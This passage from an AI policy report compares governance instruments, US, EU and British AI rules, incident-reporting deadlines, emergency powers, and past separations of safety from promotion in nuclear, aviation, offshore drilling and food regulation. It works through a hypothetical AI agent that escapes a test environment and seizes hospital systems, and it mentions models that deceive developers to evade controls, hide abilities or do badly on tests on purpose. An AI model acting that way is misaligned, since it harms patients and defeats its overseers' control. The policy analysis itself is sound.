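| Guidance | Any department, regulator or institute | Days to weeks | Nobody | None, though a court may ask why a firm ignored it | At any time |
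| Technical standard | Standards bodies, such as NIST | One to three years | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Auditors and customers | The standards body can revise it |
| Voluntary agreement | Political leaders and companies | Weeks to months | Companies that sign | Publicity and the threat of a law | Any company can walk away |
| Purchasing condition | The department that is buying, or the finance ministry for all of them | Months | Suppliers that want the contract | Loss of the contract | At the next tender |
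| Existing regulator's powers | The regulator | Months to years per case | Firms in its field | Orders and fines, subject to appeal | Courts can overturn a decision |
| New regulation | A minister or agency with authority from a statute | Six months to two years | Everyone in its scope | Fines, sometimes loss of a licence | By another regulation, or in court |
| Statute | The legislature | One to five years | Everyone in its scope | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | By another statute |
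| Emergency order | A minister or regulator with authority from a statute | Hours to days | A named company or product | Fines or prosecution | It expires, or officials or a court lift it |

How strongly a policy instrument affects firms depends on more than its legal force. Since 2014 the British government has required many of its suppliers to hold a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials. A firm that depends on government contracts will probably take that requirement more seriously than a regulation with a small fine, but a firm that sells only to consumers can ignore it.

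Britain has tended to choose from the upper half of the table. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2022 ministers asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new regulatory burdens. Ministers also dropped a plan for a new online harms regulator and gave the new powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Using an existing regulator saves the years it takes to set up a new one. But the government had conceded in 2021 that working through separate regulators could produce contradictory rules and overlapping demands on the same firm.

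Existing laws can also apply to AI without any government decision. OpenAI faces a class action over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs rely partly on California's computer-crime law and argue that the AI system's autonomy is no defence.

Statutes vary widely in how quickly they take effect. California's SB 53, on the safety of frontier models, came into force about a year after it was introduced. The EU gained the power to fine model developers more than five years after the AI Act was proposed.

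An emergency order is the fastest strong instrument, but only if the legislature has already authorized it by statute. The US Federal Aviation Administration was able to ground Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes, because Congress had given it that power long before. The US government has no such power designed for AI, and Trump's June 2026 order did not create one, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out.

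### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the results. The accord also includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

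Nobody announced a means of enforcing the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Rivals have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping the standard low, since any requirement on one will apply to the others.

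The December deadlines made the promises more concrete. By the end of the month, each company is to hire its auditor, form a team that monitors model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because the auditors start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and each company writes its own standards.

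The task force tried to go further in October, when it instructed companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. The instruction is worded as an order, but legally it is only guidance. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

Still, the accord may gain some unintended legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long acted against companies for deceiving consumers by breaking published privacy promises, and it could try the same argument about a published safety promise. The accord also gave Congress a text that six large developers have already accepted, which is useful if legislators ever want to make it compulsory.

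### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has to obey the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk.

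The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate, so a signatory can point to it as evidence that it meets the Act's duties. Signing does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators have to assume that a company complies until they can show otherwise, because the Act reserves that status for formal European standards. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both still have every duty under the Act, but each has to prove compliance in its own way and can expect more questions from the AI Office, which has the power to demand answers.

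This is a better design than the White House accord because it makes compliance easier for companies that cooperate and still holds the others to the law. But the experts missed their May 2025 deadline, and companies had about three weeks between the final text and the start of their legal duties.

### One incident and its reporting clocks

Incident-reporting laws usually set a deadline in hours or days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators of essential services, data centres and large IT contractors to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. It does not regulate AI developers as such.

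Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, with the British bill in force, a company that runs computer systems for hospitals in England and Ireland loses control of its servers to an intruder. A patient has a severe allergic reaction because doctors can't see her records. On Wednesday at 6 p.m., London time, engineers at a large Californian developer find in their logs that the intruder was one of their own AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment. The agent runs on a model that the developer already sells in Europe. The engineers shut the agent down at once, and everybody then reports as late as the rules allow.

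| Latest time, in London | Report | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | IT company's first notice to its British regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | An intruder has taken over hospital systems; cause unknown |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | IT company's full report to the same bodies | How the intruder got in and what it reached, but probably not that it was an AI agent |
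| Saturday 6 March, 6 p.m. | Developer's report to New York | An AI agent was responsible |
| Monday 8 March, 6 p.m. | Developer's report to the EU AI Office, if it signed the code, which allows five days for serious cyber security breaches | The same, and which model was involved |
| Thursday 18 March | Developer's report to California | The same |

The British government would know about the attack more than four days before New York did, but none of these rules would require anyone to tell the government that an AI agent was responsible. The National Cyber Security Centre might therefore spend those days looking for a criminal gang. No US federal statute would set a reporting deadline. Stan reported that the task force's October warning to companies covered "delayed notification", but the task force's leaders have not defined what counts as a delay.

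Developers know the cause of an incident but report it later than victims, who know little about the cause. A counterpart body should therefore have someone match the two kinds of report, and agree with other governments to share the reports the same day, as far as privacy law allows. A developer on good terms with the AI Security Institute might also telephone it directly.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of hours a developer has to report it. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though the law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's legislators followed California's definitions closely. If the patient had been unharmed, the developer might not have owed either state a report. Both deadlines also run only from when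 the company discovers or establishes what happened, so a slow internal investigation delays the report. A better rule would count the hours from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

Illinois has a different kind of check, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028, so an auditor might examine how the developer handled the March incident about a year later. That is too late to help the hospitals but may show whether the company fixed its test environment.

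### From a finding to legal text

Suppose officials who have read the Zero Energy result want developers to give the institute two weeks of pre-release access to any model that can take over a company network. This policy isn't yet a rule, because a company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of every term in it.

The drafters first need a trigger for the rule that different people would measure the same way. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A developer knows the figure before the model is finished and an inspector can check it, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. The rule could instead cover any model that, with its safeguards off, takes over a specified test network in at least five out of ten runs. This measures the danger much more directly, but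 somebody has to test every plausible model first, and a developer that knows the network can train its model to do badly on the test.

Both kinds of trigger go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and about 10²⁴ in four. A model with that ability would by then fall below even the EU's threshold. A test can go out of date sooner. In July 2026, a law that named Zero Energy would not have covered OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol, and by December a pass-or-fail result on the network could no longer distinguish the two Astra models.

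Officials also have to decide which developers a policy covers. California and New York both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts start-ups but also any rich laboratory that has no product to sell. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, would address this by "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", according to a statement from the office of Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors. Officials should test a definition by listing the actual companies it would cover and those it would exempt, then checking whether any is in the wrong group.

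Officials can also use the list to estimate costs. If six developers each release four models a year and a two-week test costs £500,000, the rule costs £12 million a year, plus whatever the developers lose from the delay. Lowering the threshold to bring in 20 smaller companies with one model each would add £10 million, nearly doubling the bill. Officials would then have to show that those 20 models carry enough of the risk to justify the extra cost.

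Consultation should catch the mistakes that remain. Developers will respond without being asked, because they have staff for this. Hospitals and small software firms often don't, so officials need to seek them out and ask a specific question, such as "what would you do if a model you rely on arrived two weeks late?" Officials should publish the replies and what they changed in response.

Last, the text needs a review date and somebody with the power to act on the review. California's technology department must reassess the law's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, though Parliament and the member states can object. The European arrangement seems better suited to a threshold that could be wrong within two years.

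### When weak rules backfire

Policymakers also have to choose between regulating companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build products on them. Britain's preference for regulating use puts most of the burden on the second group. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this approach can backfire.

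In the simplest version of their model there are two firms. A developer builds a model and brings it to safety level *a*. A downstream firm, such as a maker of medical software, then adapts the model and raises its safety to *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue, with a fraction *d* going to the developer. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the constants for revenue and cost all equal 1, the payoffs are:

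- developer: *d* × *b* − *a*²
- downstream firm: (1 − *d*) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

With an equal split and no rules, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point its extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires downstream products to reach 0.49, a level they already exceed. The developer can then add nothing, confident that the downstream firm will do all the work needed to comply with the law. The downstream firm does that work, stops at exactly 0.49, and makes almost no profit.

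| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker rule does more harm. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a rule set at 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter. Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate their shares after learning of the rule, and safety still fell to 0.49. They proved that whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety.

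In the last row, rules on both firms double the product's safety and leave both richer. The firms need a regulator to make such an agreement credible, because the downstream firm moves last and would otherwise gain by breaking its word once the developer had paid for its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The result depends on strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure perfectly, that customers pay for it, and that nobody breaks the rules. The proofs cover one developer and one downstream firm, though regulation also backfired in two of the three markets in a simulation with three downstream firms. The developer is assumed to have no competitors and no reputation to protect. Most importantly, the downstream firm is assumed to be able to make up for any safety work the developer leaves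 out. A hospital software company can add checks on what a model is allowed to do, but it can't retrain the model to stop it hiding its abilities. For risks like that, a developer that cut back on safety would leave its customers unable to comply and would lose their business.

The effect is a good reason to be suspicious of a common compromise, in which officials set a minimum standard slightly below current practice so that no firm will object, and apply it only to the firms that deal most directly with the public. No one has shown the effect in a real AI market, though, so it isn't a reason to abandon rules on use.

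### Leaving the detail to others

Since triggers and tests become outdated so quickly, legislators can set the aim in the statute and leave the method to a body that can change it. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, takes this approach. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

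Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, which promotes independent verification and so has a stake in the idea, emphasised that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

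The drawback is that elected officials are directly responsible for fewer decisions. Deciding what counts as "adequate" is a political judgment, because it sets how much danger the public must accept, and under this scheme a private firm would usually make that judgment first. If a model that a verifier had passed then caused a disaster, Congress could blame the verifier, the verifier could blame the vague law, and the Commerce Department could say that it only issued the licence. Europe has had a similar problem with technical standards, which private bodies write and sell. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to standards that form part of EU law.

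A government could recover some of the lost accountability by having a minister sign each new test standard, publish the reasons and give the legislature 30 days to reject it. The minister would rarely overrule the experts, but would have to answer for the standard.

### Who may block a model

Congress was considering two approaches to dangerous models in late 2026. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A confidential draft that Anthropic circulated and Politico published on 16 October would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court instead.

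| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| What they must find | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping control |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
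| Evaluators | Licensed, with conflict-of-interest rules | Registered, but with no licence or set standards |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, with further limits on states' power to suspend a model |

The two definitions of harm are nearly the same, and both resemble California's. The difference is who has to be convinced. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

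That omission would matter a great deal in a close case. In the invented calculation about a flagged model, a 30 per cent chance of serious danger was more than enough to justify a £50 million measure. A judge who required proof that harm was more likely than not would refuse the measure, and one who counted only the costs of blocking would refuse it even more readily. The word "imminent" is also a problem in both proposals, because no test of a model's abilities can show that somebody is about to use them.

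Critics also disliked the draft's treatment of evaluators. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim added that the department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

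One argument for the court's role is that an official who can stop a company's main product with a signature can also use the threat to extract favours or punish a critic. Hashim himself described Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Courts can also act quickly, as American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so. Hashim also judged the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

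A compromise could be based on American food law. The Food and Drug Administration can detain suspect food on its own authority for up to 30 days, but must go to court to seize it. An AI law could likewise let the commerce secretary suspend a model for two or three weeks on reasonable evidence, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge should weigh the harm on both sides. A mistaken suspension would cost the developer some weeks of sales, which is serious but recoverable.

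Policymakers also need to consider penalties. According to PolicyRisk, breaking an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act carries a maximum civil penalty of $10 million and possible criminal charges. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent limit would allow a fine of $150 million. Without the criminal charges, a developer in a close race might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey the order.

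Either proposal would remove much of the states' AI regulation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the June draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from could override all three state laws on frontier developers. That draft would have required audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so a federal law might well be stricter than the ones it replaced. One national reporting deadline would also be simpler than New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. But Congress should keep the state duties in force until the federal ones are working. Otherwise, companies could go a year or more with no legal duty to report to anyone in the United States.

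None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. For now, an American official with alarming evidence about a model can call the company, remind it of the accord or publish a warning.

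## Weighing public safety against innovation

The two proposals before Congress differ mainly over who could block a dangerous model. Whoever gets that power will still have to decide how much useful technology to give up for protection. Interior ministries and business ministries usually disagree about this because their governments have given them different jobs. Governments have four common procedures for settling the argument, and the choice of procedure can affect who wins.

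### Four procedures

Suppose an institute finds that fraudsters can trick the AI agents that process benefit claims into paying the wrong people. The interior ministry wants to keep such agents out of public services for a year, while the business ministry wants to publish guidance and keep using them.

The simplest procedure is to name a lead department, whose officials consult the others and write the draft. This favours the lead department's mandate, because other departments can amend its draft but rarely replace it. If the business ministry led, it would probably present the one-year wait as the extreme option. This procedure often leaves the fullest public record, with a consultation paper, a cost estimate and a reply to comments. But these documents give the lead department's reasons and usually omit the objections it overruled.

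A cabinet committee is a small group of ministers under a senior chair. In Britain a minister usually writes to the other members for their agreement, and they meet only if someone objects. The decision then binds every minister, including those who argued against it. Committees tend to favour compromises and politically powerful ministers, who usually include the finance minister. The minutes normally stay secret for about 20 years, so the public can't tell which mandate the committee gave less weight.

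The United States relies more on an interagency process. For important regulations, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, sends an agency's draft to other agencies and normally has up to 90 days to review it. A 1993 executive order requires the agency to tell the public afterwards what changed during the review, so the process leaves a better record than a cabinet committee does. Because the agency has to set out costs and benefits, the process favours effects that officials can price. A software company's compliance costs are much easier to estimate than a small chance of a disastrous attack. Each additional agency also makes delay more likely, which benefits those who oppose change.

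The head of government can decide in an afternoon, and may have to if two powerful ministers refuse to give way. Deciding this way favours people with access to the leader, such as the executives who persuaded Trump to cancel his signing ceremony in May, and may leave no record beyond one line in an aide's notes.

Many disputes go through two or three of these procedures. A counterpart body can improve all of them by writing one page before the decision that lists each department's preferred option, its evidence and what it would give up. After the decision, the body should add who decided and why, and publish the page without any secret material.

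### Weights and minimums

The people in the room also need a rule for comparing the options. Suppose they have three options for the benefits agents and have scored each out of 10. The scores are invented for this example.

- Option A keeps the agents out of public services for a year. It scores 9 on safety and 3 on innovation.
- Option B allows them to handle small claims, with human checks on a sample. It scores 6 and 7.
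- Option C allows them everywhere and publishes guidance. It scores 3 and 9.

One rule is to multiply each option's safety score by a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its innovation score by one minus that weight, and add the two results. For example, if the safety weight is 0.3, option C, which scores 3 on safety and 9 on innovation, gets 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2.

| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Winner |
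|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.2 | C |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | A |

C wins whenever the weight on safety is below 0.4, B wins between 0.4 and about 0.57, and A wins above that.

Another rule is to set a minimum safety score and choose the most innovative option that reaches it. A minimum of 7 leaves only A, while a minimum of 5 leaves A and B, and B is chosen because it is more innovative. Unlike a weight, which lets enough innovation make up for any loss of safety, a minimum excludes every option that falls even a fraction of a point short, however innovative it is.

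The institute can improve the scores by estimating how much fraud each option would prevent, and economists can improve them by estimating the savings. But no experiment can establish how many delayed payments are acceptable to prevent one family from losing its benefits to a thief. That is a political choice, and ministers should make it openly and before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick whichever weight or minimum produces the option they already wanted.

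Departments can also dispute the scores. Suppose the interior ministry persuades everyone that a year's delay would do less damage than the economists thought, and option A's innovation score rises from 3 to 5. All three options then tie at a weight of 0.4. C wins below that weight and A wins above it, so the compromise never wins outright. Officials should publish the scores as well as the weight and explain what 0 and 10 stand for, because a weight of 0.5 means little unless people know how much fraud separates a 3 from a 9.

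Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks, has published a combination of the two rules, with specific numbers that people can dispute. It considers an industrial risk unacceptable in almost all circumstances if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Between that level and about 1 in a million, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

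No British minister has given a comparable number for AI. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called the safety of the British public "a non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary. Taken literally, this gives safety all the weight, so the government would always choose option A and could hardly deploy AI at all. Narayan presumably meant that he would not trade away a minimum level of safety. He didn't say what that level was, so the business ministry and the Home Office can each believe that he agrees with them.

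### Nuclear power

Weighing public safety against innovation depends on having someone argue for each. In several industries, governments gave both jobs to a single agency and separated them only after a disaster or years of criticism.

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage commercial nuclear power and also to regulate its safety. The commission tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", according to *Our History*, published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the location of plants and the environment.

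The commission tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it removed its regulatory staff from the general manager's control and had their director report directly to the commissioners, and two years later it moved them to offices in another town. But the same commissioners remained responsible for promotion, regulation and nuclear weapons. According to an official short history from the NRC, these functions were "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", and the priority the commission gave to its military and promotional work led to a gradual loss of public confidence.

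By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote it and regulate its safety. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. About 6,300 of its employees went to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and about 2,000 went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975 with safety regulation as its only task.

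Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The accident released little dangerous radiation, but it showed that a single-purpose regulator could also overlook things. The NRC had to pay much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that can grow into large accidents. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the split, ends in the early 1980s, when both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them.

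The main criticism of the NRC since then has been that it became too restrictive. In an executive order of May 2025, Trump pointed out that companies had completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. A regulator responsible only for safety would plausibly be too cautious, because people blame its officials for a meltdown but not for a clean power station that a company gave up trying to build.

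The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the NRC was already in charge for the last few years of the productive period. Growth in electricity demand also slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled many reactors that regulators had already approved. Regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it is very hard to say how much of the decline it caused.

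Congress and the president have nevertheless moved the NRC part of the way back. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told it to rewrite its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Trump's order set a deadline of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* put it, directed the regulator "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". The resulting changes came quickly in 2026:

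- In July the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the most consequential in a generation.
- In October it finished a rule that lets companies support an application with data from demonstration reactors run by the energy and war departments. They must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
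- Later that month it changed contested licensing hearings so that most would end in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, Newsroom America reported.
- In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and other important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support.

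These reforms carry different risks. A shorter hearing can still consider the same evidence if the staff prepare for it. Ending the safety committee's review of routine designs removes a group of outsiders who might have noticed that a design was less routine than it seemed. The rule on demonstration data partly restores the old arrangement, since the Department of Energy inherited the job of developing nuclear technology and will now supply some of the regulator's evidence. The NRC must still judge that evidence for itself and, by law, ensure "adequate protection" of the public. It will take years to learn whether reactors licensed this way are as safe as the older ones.

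### Aviation

Congress made a much smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). From 1958 the agency had a duty to promote air commerce as well as keep flying safe. On 11 May 1996 a cargo hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Federal officials quickly assured the public that the airline was safe, then grounded it five weeks later.

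After an earlier cargo fire in 1988, accident investigators at the NTSB had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of this type. The FAA refused because it calculated that the cost would exceed the benefit.

That autumn Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety and security the agency's highest priorities. The FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In the report accompanying the bill, legislators wrote that they wanted to address a public perception that promoting air commerce conflicted with ensuring safety, and that they did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did.

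A joint team of officials, airlines and manufacturers estimated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent in the ten years from 1998. The new wording probably contributed little to this fall. Much more of it came from specific measures, including a 1998 rule that finally required the detectors and extinguishers.

The statute's wording also did not stop the FAA from leaving much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before the aircraft's two crashes, which killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress passed another law that tightened the agency's control over those employees. Officials who depend on a company for expertise can trust it too much, even if the statute tells them to put safety first.

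### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill of about 4.9 million barrels, the largest in American history. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, regulated the drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. The president's commission on the spill concluded that the service had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around*.

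Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its break-up. A revenue office opened that October, and separate bureaus for leasing and for safety followed about a year later. The commission's co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly, wanted more separation. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, they objected early in 2011 that all the interim agency's divisions still reported to the same senior official.

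In *Reform in Real Time*, the public administration scholar Carrigan found that the break-up changed very little. The revenue staff had always worked in Colorado, far from the drilling engineers on the Gulf coast, so their separation was mostly a change of name. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system. Officials identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other and arranged for all of that work to continue. One senior official expected staff to keep walking down the hall to settle problems.

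The government also had a reason for joining the functions in 1982. Until then two agencies shared the offshore work, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". An official inquiry found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid royalties.

Carrigan's figures suggest that politicians' attention mattered at least as much as how the service was organised. Between 1982 and 1995, the service testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. In the next 14 years it testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land, and in 2010 alone it testified at 13. Public opinion moved similarly. In March 2010 Americans put energy production ahead of the environment by 7 percentage points. A month after the explosion they favoured the environment by 16 points, but by the following March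 energy was ahead again, by 9. Safety officials may therefore have only a few months of public support in which to get a difficult rule adopted.

The reforms that affected work on the rigs were new rules and money. One rule required better testing of blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. Another made companies adopt safety plans that the industry had long recommended but regulators had not required. The service had begun drafting that rule in 2006, but it was finished only because of the spill.

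On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior undid half of the break-up, merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration but leaving the revenue office separate. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* attributes the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures and promises less duplication and better use of experts. Snow (2011) reported in *Panel* that the spill commission had also called bad management by three companies the biggest single cause. But part of a regulator's job is to catch bad management, so this finding doesn't clear the old service of blame.

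Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists questioned the merger because it reverses key reforms. Their objection has some merit, since under the order the new body is also expected to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. However, all the post-2010 safety rules remain. And if Carrigan is right that the bureaus never really separated, merging them should pose less danger to workers and save less money than the two sides expect.

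### British food

British officials first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farming. For years ministers assured the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human brain disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain.

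Tony Blair's government, elected in 1997, moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. The agency has no minister of its own, reports to Parliament through health ministers, and can publish the advice it gives to government. The agriculture ministry ceased to exist a year later, after a badly handled outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

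The official inquiry into BSE, which reported in October 2000, concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers and that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, and were so worried about causing alarm that they reassured the public too much. These findings do not fully support the usual explanation that the ministry sacrificed consumers to farmers. A dual mandate could still have contributed, because people find it easier to believe a risk is remote when the alternative would ruin an industry they look after. A right to publish would have helped with either problem, since outside scientists could have questioned the evidence behind the reassurance.

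The separation was partly reversed in 2010, when the coalition government moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and much of food labelling to the environment department. After horse meat turned up in products labelled as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office found that this division of work had caused confusion about who was in charge.

### What separation can do

These cases are a biased sample, because governments rarely investigate a combined agency that has had no disaster. Broader evidence is mixed, even within one scholar's work. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan studied a wide range of US federal agencies and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. But in a 2017 book, Carrigan argued that giving a regulator competing missions is sometimes better than separating them. Both can be true, because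 an agency with many tasks may do each less well, while splitting closely connected work between two agencies creates new failures between them.

Separation seems most useful for decisions in which one person could trade safety for growth without anyone noticing, such as approving a reactor or telling the public that beef is safe. It is less useful for work in which both sides need the same facts every day. However the work is divided, the safety staff need their own budget and experts, and somebody has to keep asking about their work in years without a crisis.

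This evidence suggests that Britain's AI Taskforce is well placed to coordinate policy but shouldn't make the final decisions on safety. It has a growth remit and shares an office with the AI Security Institute, so its officials can learn that a model is dangerous before they put it into hospitals. But combining promotion and safety can undermine trust. The Atomic Energy Commission gave its safety staff their own director and building, yet critics distrusted them because the commission's leaders were also responsible for promoting atomic energy. Similarly, Narayan leads work on both AI adoption and safety. Lord Vallance, who chairs the Taskforce, also chairs a project to promote growth between Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Cabinet Office.

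Britain could keep the convenience and reduce the conflict without another reorganisation. A minister with no adoption targets, perhaps the home secretary, could present the case for safety whenever a finding conflicts with the Taskforce's plans.

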